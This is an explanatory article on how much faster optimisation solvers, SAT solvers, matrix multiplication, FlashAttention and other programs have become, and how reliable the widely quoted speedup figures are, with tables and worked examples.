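The dual simplex method uses a second problem, called the dual, that accompanies every linear program and puts a price on each scarce resource. The factory's dual is to minimize the total value of the 12 machine-hours and six tonnes, with prices high enough that no product earns more than the resources it uses are worth. The solution is $1,500 an hour and $500 a tonne, or $21,000 in all, which equals the best profit. One more machine-hour would raise that profit by $1,500. The original, or primal, simplex method improves the profit while staying within the constraints. The dual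 method starts with prices that are high enough, keeps them so, and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Lemke proposed it in 1954, but for decades solvers used it almost entirely to re-solve a model after a small change.

The airline model shows how much the choice of method can matter. The primal method stalled on it because so many constraints met at the same corners that step after step brought no extra profit. Bixby's slides *Linear Programming* (2022) give these times for one version of CPLEX, the solver he began selling in 1988, on one workstation:

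| Method | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, standard rule | 2,440 |
| Interior-point | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge rule | 273 |

The steepest-edge rule picks the next move by its improvement per unit of distance, while the standard rule ignores distance. Switching from the primal to the dual method made the solver 11 times faster, and using the steepest-edge rule made it a further nine times faster.

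Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. They move through the middle of the permitted region instead of along its edge. The solver adds a penalty for coming close to a constraint, then gradually reduces that penalty. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, but these methods need far fewer steps than the simplex method. They are fast in practice and, unlike the simplex method, also have a good worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee is a poor guide to which method will be faster on a given model. On the airline model, the best dual simplex program was five times faster than the interior-point one. On a crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and 1.3 million variables, the dual simplex took 416 seconds and an interior-point method took 26.

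Some of the speedups that customers noticed came mostly from hardware. In the 1990s, American Airlines and US Air were considering a merger and needed to plan a combined fleet quickly. IBM's solver took three to four hours, and a new interior-point version of CPLEX on Silicon Graphics computers took five minutes. Bixby attributes this 40-fold gain to three changes: newer hardware (a factor of three to four), running on eight processors (four to five), and a better order for eliminating unknowns (three to four).

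### The 43,000-fold claim

The most quoted figure for software progress comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. In 2010, President Obama's science and technology advisers published his example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but only about a minute in 2003. Grötschel split this 43-million-fold gain into a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

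The blog post *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) quoted the passage in an argument about government spending on supercomputers. *A World Run on Algorithms* (2013), an Atlantic Council policy paper, made the broader claim of an "astounding 43,000-fold" improvement in algorithm performance. That sentence does not indicate that the number comes from a single model.

The claim almost certainly rests on measurements in Bixby's slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Bixby used three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 to solve a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. He started the oldest version in Houston on 13 November 2002, and it was still running when he gave progress reports from Berlin, Dagstuhl and Amsterdam.

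| Version of CPLEX | Time | Gain over 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

This is a sound fixed-hardware comparison, but nobody measured the 82 years. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the figure seems to combine the measured time with a round estimate of hardware progress. A typical computer of 1988 probably could not have held the model in memory. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest model Bixby's team could handle in 1999, on a PC with 512 megabytes of memory, had only slightly more variables than this one.

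The model is also unusually favourable to software. Across his whole test set, Bixby found that software became 3,300 times faster on average between 1988 and 2004, while machines became 1,600 times faster. Software therefore improved about twice as much as hardware, compared with more than 30 times as much in the famous example. Even the average favours software, because Bixby compared the 1988 primal simplex program with whichever of three later methods was fastest on each model. A user would have to run all three at once to get that speed every time.

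The 43,500-fold gain also accumulated over 15 years from all the changes above, not from a single discovery. Progress then nearly stopped. Bixby saw no significant improvement in the algorithms from 2004 until about 2015, and only about a threefold gain for simplex programs on large models in the seven years after that. He has an interest in reporting progress, since he co-founded the company behind CPLEX and later worked for its rival Gurobi. That makes his admission that it stopped more credible.

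### Solvers of 2001 and 2020 on one machine

Koch and colleagues made a more representative comparison, using many instances and several companies' solvers. They ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same eight-core PC. For each instance, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, since a user with a hard problem would want the best program available. They measured the hardware speedup separately by timing an unchanged part of CPLEX on an old Pentium III and on the eight-core PC.

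| Type of problem | Hardware gain | Software gain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The hardware gain over twenty years is far smaller than the factor of about 1,000 that Moore's law would suggest, and it fell by half when the PC's other cores were busy. The hardware and software gains are not completely separate, because the new solvers could use all eight cores and most of the old ones could use only one.

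The software figures are (slightly adjusted) geometric means. The geometric mean of two gains is the square root of their product, so gains of 2 and 200 average 20 instead of 101. This keeps a few enormous gains from dominating, but it doesn't show how much the gains vary. Koch and colleagues list the combined effect of hardware and software for nine instances. One took 54 seconds with the old hardware and software and 1.6 seconds with the new, a gain of 33. Another went from 32 hours to 2.7 seconds, a gain of nearly 44,000.

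The average of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 instances that the old solvers could finish within a day. In the newest of the three collections, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 instances, even on the modern PC. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues therefore think that their average understates the progress, but the size of the understatement depends on how long the old solvers would have taken, which is unknown. If we assume that they would have finished exactly at the time limit, the gain on that collection is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of a day. Counting each failure as ten times the daily limit raises the gain to 1,647.

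Faster machines would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 instances took them between two and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times faster would have let them solve few more instances within two hours. Most of the other instances they couldn't solve in that time were far too hard for them, and better methods made those instances solvable.

Other biases favour the new solvers. Their developers had tuned them on the same public collections, and people tend to submit instances because existing solvers struggle with them. The measured speedup also depends heavily on how long the old program took on the chosen instances. In an earlier comparison by Bixby's team, the CPLEX of 2002 was about 12 times faster than that of 1997 on average, but 528 times faster on the instances that took the older version more than 27 hours.

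### Decisions that must be whole numbers

If the factory can only make whole batches, the plan (3, 1.5) is no longer possible. Rounding down to (3, 1) earns 19, which is not the best it can do. The standard method, branch-and-bound, finds the best plan by solving a series of ordinary linear programs:

1. Ignore the whole-number requirement. The best plan is (3, 1.5), which earns 21, so no whole-number plan can earn more than 21.
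2. Since y can't be 1.5, split the problem into two branches, one with y ≥ 2 and one with y ≤ 1.
3. With y ≥ 2, the best plan is (2, 2). It earns 18 and uses whole numbers, so keep it as the best so far.
4. With y ≤ 1, the best plan is (3⅓, 1), which earns 20⅔. Split this branch into x ≥ 4 and x ≤ 3.
5. With x ≥ 4, the best plan is (4, 0), which earns 20. The branch with x ≤ 3 can't earn more than 20⅔, and every whole-number plan earns a whole number, so it can't beat 20. Skip it and stop.

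The solver needed only four linear programs here, but the number of branches can double with each further variable. Cutting planes reduce the branching. Adding the factory's two constraints together gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. If x and y are whole numbers, their sum is too, so it can be at most 4. The new constraint x + y ≤ 4 rules out (3, 1.5) without ruling out any whole-number plan. With it, the first linear program gives (4, 0), which is a whole-number plan, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

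Cutting planes can greatly reduce the search on real models. Bixby describes a supply-chain scheduling problem for which the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 branches. Ten years later, CPLEX added 215 cutting planes and examined 12 branches.

Mathematicians used cutting planes as early as 1954, and by the 1980s they had shown that the technique could solve real problems that ordinary branch-and-bound could not. But commercial solvers kept using 1970s methods until the late 1990s. In 1998, CPLEX's developers went through the backlog of published ideas and added as many as they could. That version was more than ten times faster than the previous one, the largest speedup in CPLEX's history.

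In 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 models using identical computers. For each pair of consecutive versions, he divided the older version's time by the newer version's on every model that at least one of them solved within 30,000 seconds, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. Multiplying the means gave a total speedup of over 29,000 times. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) extended the calculation to Gurobi, whose first version was about as fast as the last CPLEX version Bixby tested. Gurobi became about 20 times faster by 2013, which gives the commonly quoted software speedup of 580,000 times (29,000 × 20) from 1991 to 2013.

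Multiplying the ratios assumes that each version's gain applies to the same models, but the models change from pair to pair. The early ratios come from models that the early versions could solve, while the later ones include harder models that only later versions could solve. A model that was solved much faster after the 1994 gain may have been solved no faster after the 1998 one. The product is therefore an estimate of the speedup for a hypothetical typical model, and Bixby calls it "projected".

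Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these CPLEX versions directly, on 1,734 models with the same time limit. Koch and colleagues report his average gain as 67.9, which is more than 400 times smaller than Bixby's figure. This average is too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models in Lodi's larger set, so most of the old times in the average must be the time limit, when the true times were longer. The real gain was very large, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 580,000.

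Bertsimas and colleagues also multiply the 580,000-fold software speed-up by 320,000 for hardware to get a combined speed-up of 200 billion. Their hardware factor is the growth in speed of the world's fastest supercomputers, which gain most of their speed by using huge numbers of processors together. An ordinary solver on an ordinary computer gains far less from faster hardware, only 20-fold over two decades in Koch's tests.

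### Learning from contradictions

In his 2017 slides, Bixby said that modern software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a modern machine by a factor of about 300. Researchers who work on another kind of solver have run a comparison of this sort.

A SAT solver (the name is short for satisfiability) looks for a way to make a logical formula true, or proves that there is none. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Each variable is either true or false, so n variables have 2ⁿ combinations. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one part of every clause must be true. Suppose a formula contains these three clauses, along with many others that involve variables such as p and q:

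(not a) or (not d) or e

(not a) or (not d) or f

(not e) or (not f)

Until the mid-1990s, the leading method was to guess the value of one variable, work out what follows, guess another, and go back one guess after a contradiction. Suppose the solver sets a, p, q and d to true, in that order. The first clause then makes e true, the second makes f true, and the third forbids both from being true. The solver goes back and sets d to false. If other clauses rule that out too, it changes q, sets d to true again, and reaches the same contradiction. With 30 variables between a and d instead of two, this could happen about a billion times.

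Conflict-driven clause learning avoids the repetition. When the solver reaches the contradiction, it traces the cause to a and d and adds the clause "(not a) or (not d)" to the formula. From then on, whenever a is true, the solver immediately sets d to false, whatever p and q are. It can also go straight back to its guess about a without trying other values for q and p. How much work this saves depends on how often the same contradictions would have come up again, which nobody can calculate from the size of the formula.

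Later solvers also spent less time checking clauses by tracking only two parts of each one. They recheck a clause only when one of these parts becomes false, because a clause with two parts still undecided can't yet force the value of any variable.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019, running all six on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 instances. The table gives the number solved.

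| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved between 77 and 106 instances, and old solvers on the new computer solved between 71 and 93. Fichte and colleagues call this a slight advantage for software, but the ranges overlap, so it is closer to a draw. It is also far from Bixby's factor of 300, although a count of solved instances can't be converted into a speed-up. New solvers on the new computer did best and solved nearly every instance.

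The race doesn't measure the gain from clause learning, the largest software advance, because Grasp, the oldest solver in the race, already used it. Fichte and colleagues also had to reject many recent competition instances that were too large for the 1999 machine, and they warn that other instances or solvers might give a different result.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

In 2020, none of the leading linear or mixed-integer solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), chips also used to train AI models. GPUs are fast when they can do the same simple operation on many numbers at once. But the simplex method takes steps one after another, and interior-point methods spend much of their time solving systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zeros, which GPUs handle badly.

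First-order methods suit GPUs much better. For the factory, such a method would start with any plan and any resource prices, then repeatedly adjust both. It increases planned production of a product that earns more than its resources cost, and reduces production of one that earns less. It raises the price of a resource if the plan uses more than there is, and lowers it if some is left over. At $1,500 an hour and $500 a tonne, the resources for a batch cost exactly what the batch earns, $5,000 for the first product and $4,000 for the second, so the adjustments stop. Each round needs little more than multiplying the coefficients by the current plan and prices, which a GPU can do for all the constraints at once. However, reaching an accurate answer can take a great many rounds.

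PDLP made this approach practical for linear programs and ran on ordinary processors. Its successor, cuPDLP, ran on GPUs. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) changed how the method takes its steps and when it restarts, making it 2.5 to 6.8 times faster than cuPDLP on the same GPU, depending on the test set and the accuracy required.

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has run public comparisons of solvers since about 1998. Mittelmann's *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (2025) includes these average times for 65 linear programs:

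| Solver | Processor | Average time (seconds) | Solved, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Desktop processor | 25.3 | 65 |
| PDLP | Desktop processor | 421 | 50 |
| cuPDLP | H100 GPU | 47.1 | 56 |
| cuPDLPx | H100 GPU | 41.1 | 61 |
| cuOpt | H100 GPU | 22.4 | 62 |
| COPT, GPU version | H100 GPU | 21.2 | 64 |

On a desktop processor, PDLP was about 17 times slower than COPT, a leading commercial solver. On an H100 GPU, the best first-order programs roughly matched COPT. This is a large improvement for first-order methods, but users gain little because the H100 is a data-centre chip that costs far more than a desktop processor. The GPU programs also had a time limit of 1,000 seconds, compared with 15,000 for the others, so their failures probably raised their average times less.

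The test also required only a good plan, which need not be a corner. Branch-and-bound needs a corner to start from, and in Mittelmann's tests, finding one added 52% to COPT's time on the desktop processor.

GPUs matter more for very large models. Mittelmann tested six models with 31 million to 126 million variables. cuPDLP solved all six, taking between 19 minutes and two hours for each. Most of the other GPU programs were faster on the smaller models, but each ran out of memory or time on at least three of these six. Interior-point methods also have trouble at this size. They needed about 256 gigabytes of memory for a 29-million-variable model that researchers published in 2008, and the first successful run, in 2009, took 139 days.

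## Fitting the same computation to the machine

First-order methods run well on GPUs because their arithmetic suits the chip. Programmers can also keep an existing method's arithmetic and change how the machine carries it out, which is called performance engineering.

### From Python to tuned C

In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued that transistors can't shrink much further, so future gains will have to come largely from software, algorithms and chip design. One of their examples was multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, or grids of numbers. To get one entry of the result, a program multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Computing every entry takes about 137 billion operations.

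Tao Schardl, one of Leiserson's co-authors, lists the stages of the MIT course version of this experiment in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023), the source of the times below. The last two columns are calculated from those times and the machine's peak speed, about 835 billion operations a second.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.0008% |
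| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 13% |
| Vector code from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 42% |

Python is slow because it interprets the program line by line, repeating that work for every multiplication. Java removes most of this overhead because, as Algorithmica's *Programming Languages* explains, it translates the most heavily used parts of a program into machine instructions while the program runs. A C compiler translates the whole program before it runs.

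The next gain comes from reading memory in a better order. Processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. According to UC Riverside's slides on the experiment, the test machine fetches 64 bytes at a time, enough for eight numbers. C stores a matrix row by row, but the plain program reads down the columns of the second matrix. It uses one of the eight numbers it fetched, then jumps to the next row, and the cache has usually discarded the other seven by the time they are needed. Swapping two of the loops makes the program read along the rows instead. It does the same multiplications and additions but runs 6.5 times faster.

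Turning on compiler optimisation only requires changing a setting. It removes unneeded instructions, such as those that store a value in memory and immediately load it again. Sharing the work among all 18 cores (the separate processors on the machine's two chips) then makes the program another 18 times faster, which is normally the largest speedup possible with 18 cores.

Even with the loops in the better order, the program reads the whole second matrix for every row of the result. That matrix takes up 134 megabytes, and the largest cache holds only 25. Splitting each matrix into quarters turns the multiplication into eight smaller ones, and further splitting produces blocks that fit in the cache, where the program can use each number many times before discarding it. (Schardl's slides list a gain of 1.4 for this stage, but the running times work out to 2.3.) Repeated splitting also saves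 programmers from choosing block sizes by hand, which takes three sizes and 12 nested loops for three levels of cache. UC Riverside warns that it is easy to choose badly because other programs may be using the same cache.

The last two stages use vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. The compiler can generate them, but the programmer made the program another 1.8 times faster by choosing them by hand.

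Overall, the program became about 54,000 times faster on the same machine. Using the idle cores accounts for a factor of 18, which leaves a factor of 3,000 for everything else. An MIT CSAIL interview about the published experiment includes a higher total, about 60,000, and a warning that most applications won't gain as much.

Much of the total speedup depends on starting from plain Python, and the measured gap between Python and C varies between sources. C is 18 times as fast as Python in Schardl's table and 47 times as fast on a slide from a lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) describes a rerun in which C's advantage was even larger. Plain Python is also a poor choice for matrix multiplication. Intel's ready-made library reached 40.1% of peak in the slides of FastCode (2024), the group that maintains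 the course material, so someone who already used that library would gain almost nothing from the final program.

### The ceiling

A machine's peak rate is the number of operations it could do a second if its arithmetic units were always busy. The test machine has two chips with nine cores each. Each core runs at 2.9 billion cycles a second and can do 16 operations per cycle, so the machine's peak rate is 2 × 9 × 2.9 billion × 16, or about 835 billion operations a second. Doing 137 billion operations therefore takes at least 0.16 seconds, however the code is written.

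A program that runs at a fraction u of the machine's peak rate can become at most 1/u times faster. At 40% of peak, that is 2.5 times, while the Python version could still become about 128,000 times faster. The machine limits the gain from performance engineering, whereas the FFT's gain over the direct method keeps growing with problem size. Getting below 0.16 seconds would take a faster machine or a method that needs fewer operations, such as one from the theory of fast matrix multiplication.

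### Moving less data: FlashAttention

A processor can reach its peak rate only if data arrives in time. In Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication*, the same code starts to slow down when the matrices reach about 256 rows and columns and no longer fit in the cache. Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel warn in *How To Write Fast Numerical Code* that code designed only to minimise operations often runs at least ten times slower than it could.

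The imbalance is severe on GPUs. Nvidia rates its A100, a chip widely used for AI, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for matrix multiplication. Its main memory supplies 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes a second, or at most a trillion 16-bit numbers. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip has to use each number it fetches in roughly 300 to 400 operations. Multiplying large matrices can do that, because each entry takes part in thousands of operations. Adding two lists uses each entry once, so the arithmetic units sit idle nearly all the time. The A100's on-chip memory is about ten times faster than its main memory, but it holds only about 20 megabytes, compared with 40 to 80 gigabytes.

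Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, used this fast memory to speed up attention, a central step in the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and attention lets each token draw information from the others. For each of N tokens, the model calculates three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. Attention then takes three steps:

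1. Multiply every query by every key, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives N² scores, one for each pair of tokens.
2. Turn each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The usual formula, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. Use the weights to average the values.

The standard program writes all N² scores to main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, writes the N² weights, and reads those back for the last step. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, N is 1,024 and d is 64. Each table of scores or weights therefore has about a million entries, 16 times as many as the table of queries.

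FlashAttention never writes these large tables to main memory. It uses a technique called tiling, which loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, calculates their scores with a block of queries, and immediately adds the result to a running average. This is difficult because softmax divides by a total over all the scores, which isn't available until the program has processed the last block. Programs also subtract the highest score from all the others first, to avoid numbers too large to store, and a later block may contain a higher one.

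The solution is a running softmax, which keeps the highest score so far, the sum of the weights, and the weighted total of the values. When a higher score appears, the program scales both sums down to match the new maximum. Suppose one token has scores of 1 and 2 in the first block and 3 and 1 in the second, with corresponding values of 8, 6, 4 and 12. To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses powers of 2 as weights instead of powers of e.

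| Stage | Highest score | Sum of weights | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first block | 2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| First block scaled down by half | 3 | 0.75 | 5 |
| After second block | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The answer is 12 ÷ 2 = 6. Computing everything at once gives weights of 2, 4, 8 and 2, which add up to 16, and a weighted total of 96, so the answer is again 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Apart from rounding, FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention.

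It doesn't lower the operation count. Training needs the weights a second time, to work out how to change the parameters, and FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them. Dao and colleagues measured the effect of this on an A100, with GPT-2's settings:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
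| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Operations rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell ninefold and the time fell by a factor of 5.7. At 1.5 trillion bytes a second, moving 40.3 gigabytes takes 27 milliseconds, most of the standard program's running time, while moving 4.4 gigabytes takes three. (The printed operation counts look too low for the stated settings, where just one of the multiplications takes 137 billion operations, but the comparison between the two programs is plausible.)

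Whole training runs sped up less, because attention is only part of the work. The small version of GPT-2 trained in 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 3.5 times faster than with code from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software (9.5 days), and 1.7 times faster than with Nvidia's Megatron-LM (4.7 days). BERT, another language model, trained only 15% faster with FlashAttention than with the code Nvidia had used to set a speed record for training it.

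FlashAttention still does O(N²) arithmetic. Its memory traffic also grows with N², as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes, but with a much smaller constant. The memory needed for intermediate results falls from O(N²) to O(N), which makes longer texts practical. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts four times as long and still finished sooner than Megatron-LM did at the original length.

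Other researchers had designed approximate forms of attention whose operation count grows only linearly with N. Many of these were no faster in practice, because their designers had counted operations and neglected memory traffic. In Dao and colleagues' tests, some approximate methods became faster than FlashAttention once texts reached between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can achieve a better growth rate in memory traffic than FlashAttention across all sizes of fast memory.

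FlashAttention-2 divides the work among the chip's processors more effectively. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 target two later generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Dao and colleagues had warned that their code might not transfer between chip designs, and that each new form of attention would need its own low-level program. The labour of writing these programs is one reason people are interested in AI systems that tune code.

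### From a year to a day

Programmers often combine performance engineering with a better algorithm. Appel (1985), in *An Efficient Program for Many-Body Simulation*, describes how he used his hierarchical method to simulate 10,000 galaxies in 20 hours on a VAX minicomputer. He estimated that a simple all-pairs program would have needed 8,000 hours. Bentley's summary in O'Reilly's *Column 6*, a chapter of *Programming Pearls*, is that Appel cut the run time from a year to a day. Appel splits the gain into six factors:

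| Level | Change | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Treats distant groups of galaxies as single bodies | 12 |
| Algorithm | Simulates tight clusters separately, so the whole system needs fewer time steps | 2 |
| Data structure | Groups fit the galaxies better as these cluster together | 2 |
| Data structure and code | Uses 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones | 2 |
| Code | Main routine written by hand in machine-level instructions | 2.5 |
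| Hardware | Adds a floating-point accelerator to the VAX | 2 |

The factors multiply to 480, but the total speedup, from 8,000 hours to 20, was 400-fold. The first two factors are consistent with Appel's other figures. The simple program would have taken eight hours per time step, and the first version of the new one took 40 minutes, a factor of 12. The new program also needed about 500 steps instead of 1,000. Together, these changes brought the run down to about 340 hours. The other four should have cut that 20-fold, but they cut it only 17-fold, to 20 hours.

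Two of those four factors, the accelerator and the switch from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, depend on each other. In a test with 1,000 bodies, the accelerator cut the time from 74 seconds to 28 with 64-bit numbers, a factor of 2.6, and from 25 seconds to 16 with 32-bit numbers, a factor of 1.6. The two changes together made the program 4.6 times faster. Appel didn't time the clustering effect or the hand-written routine in as much detail, so it isn't clear where the shortfall arose.

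Appel's program could use 32-bit numbers only because of the new data structure, which stores each galaxy's position relative to its group. This keeps the numbers in a narrow range, so the extra digits are unnecessary.

At this problem size, the better algorithm contributed less than its formula suggests. Going from n² to n log₂ n would give a gain of about 750 for 10,000 bodies if the constant factors were equal. The actual gain of 12 means the new method's constant factor was about 60 times larger.

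Without the accelerator, the software gain is about 200-fold. Appel estimated that the simple method would take 5,000 hours if a programmer also tuned it by hand. Against that fairer baseline, the software gain is about 125-fold. The tuned simple program would have taken about 16 hours on a Cray-1, but that machine cost around 40 times as much as the VAX.

### Amdahl's law

Appel knew which routine to rewrite because he had measured where the time went. One procedure took 98% of it. Suppose such a procedure takes a share p of a program's running time, and a programmer makes it s times faster. If the old running time is 1, the rest of the program still takes 1 − p and the procedure now takes p/s. The gain for the whole program is therefore

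1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. With p = 0.98 and s = 2.5, the gain is 1/(0.02 + 0.392), or 2.4. Once the procedure is 49 times faster, it takes only as long as the rest of the program, which was 2% of the original running time, and the total gain is 25. Beyond that point, the rest of the program takes most of the running time. Even if the procedure took no time at all, the gain would be only 1/0.02, or 50.

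Adding processors has the same limit. If 95% of a program's work can be divided evenly and the other 5% can't be divided, 128 cores make the program at most 17 times faster.

### Clusters that lose to one thread

Amdahl's law leaves out the work of coordinating many processors, which can take more time than the extra processors save. *Scalability! But at what COST?* (McSherry, Isard and Murray, 2015) took published timings for systems that spread large data-processing jobs over many cores and compared them with competent single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions on one core. A system's COST is the number of cores it needs to run faster than the single-threaded program. Many systems needed hundreds, and others were slower in every published configuration.

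One test was PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. According to Shun's slides of the same title, the Naiad system needed 16 cores to run faster than a single thread, GraphLab needed 512, and GraphX was never faster. Another test was to find which users in a copy of the Twitter network are connected, directly or through others. GraphLab took 242 seconds and GraphX took 251, each on 128 cores, while the single thread took 153, according to slides from the University of Cambridge. GraphLab therefore used about 200 times as much processor time as the single-threaded program.

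Someone who replaced GraphLab with the single-threaded program could claim a 200-fold reduction in processor time, although most of it would come from removing overhead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clusters, because their systems were prototypes and ran on different hardware from the single-threaded program, which ran on McSherry's laptop, according to his blog post on the work. A cluster can also keep working when one of its machines fails.

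## How often large software gains occur

The programs described so far are well known because they gained so much, so they are a poor guide to how much most software improves. The science advisers who published Grötschel's 43,000-fold example overlooked this when they wrote that algorithms had outpaced processors "in many areas". Sherry and Thompson objected that the evidence came from linear programming alone.

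### A survey of 113 families

Sherry and Thompson wanted a sample that didn't depend on how much each algorithm had improved. They picked eleven fields of computer science from the courses at 20 leading universities, then chose a textbook for each field and decade since the 1960s, 57 books in all. They included a problem if a textbook discussed it and at least one research paper addressed it. Using the textbooks and 1,137 research papers, they sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered its family's asymptotic complexity.

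By that test, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson turned each family's total gain into an average annual rate and compared it with the growth in processors' SPECInt scores.

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

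In the survey, 30% of algorithm families kept up with hardware at a problem size (n) of one million, and 43% did at one billion. People often repeat these results as "30–43%", which can look like a margin of error. The median family beats hardware only when n is above a trillion.

The results barely depend on how one divides problems into families. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson's earlier draft of the survey, used 128 families and found the same medians, with 17%, 30% and 45% of families outpacing hardware. The draft also mentions that hardware had become 50,000 times faster since 1978, or about 32% a year.

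Just under half of the 113 families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. In these fast-improving families, the first algorithm usually took exponential time and a later one didn't. One example is finding which order of multiplying a chain of matrices takes the least arithmetic. A chain of 21 matrices can be multiplied in about 6.6 billion orders, but a program that saves the best order for each shorter stretch of the chain needs only about 21³, or 9,261, steps.

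For a chain of 1,000 matrices, the number of possible multiplication orders has nearly 600 digits. The calculated gain is therefore enormous, but it is measured against a calculation nobody could have run. An annual rate of 1,000% means that a problem went from impossible to possible, not that anyone saved that much computation. If a family went from one exponential algorithm to another, Sherry and Thompson counted no gain, because large problems remained impossible.

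Annual rates also don't show when the gains came. For a list of a million numbers, the number of steps needed to solve the maximum-subarray problem fell by a factor of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. This averages 93% a year from 1977 to 2019, but all of the gain came in the first five years.

The survey's yearly probabilities are more useful for estimating how likely the next step change is. Between 1940 and 2019, a family whose best method was quadratic had on average a 0.5% chance per year of getting a linear one. At that rate, about 22% of such families would get one within 50 years. Going from cubic to quadratic was about three times as likely, at 1.55% a year.

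These averages include the unusually productive 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families known by then. The share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries or moved on to approximate methods, or that many algorithms could not be improved further. The last explanation has the most evidence. Liu (2021) collected lower bounds for the same problems and found that the algorithms for over three-quarters of them were already very close to optimal. Later papers from the same group report that a smaller share of problems, between about half and 64%, have reached the optimum.

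Sherry and Thompson's step counts showed that constant factors have little effect on these results. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time (a fixed power of n), the constants even fell by 28% on average.

### Gains the survey leaves out

Sherry and Thompson considered only exact algorithms and judged them by their worst case. By this measure, simplex programs made no progress in the years when they became thousands of times faster on real models, because their worst case stayed exponential. Clause learning wouldn't count either, since it helps only on formulas where contradictions recur. Nor would Barnes-Hut, which gives approximate answers, or FlashAttention, which does slightly more arithmetic than the program it replaced. The survey therefore shows how often one kind of gain occurs and misses much of the speedup users noticed.

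Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* by looking for approximate methods with a proven limit on the error for 118 problems, nearly the same set. About a fifth of the problems had benefited from such methods. One is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Finding the exact solution for one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method needs only about n³ steps for n stops and guarantees a trip no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

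For 85–90% of the problems, though, approximation brought no noticeable speedup at any of the sizes and error limits that Li and colleagues tried. Most gains were either negligible or enormous. Their count omits methods whose running time or error nobody had analysed. Many practical programs use rules of thumb that usually give good answers without guaranteeing them.

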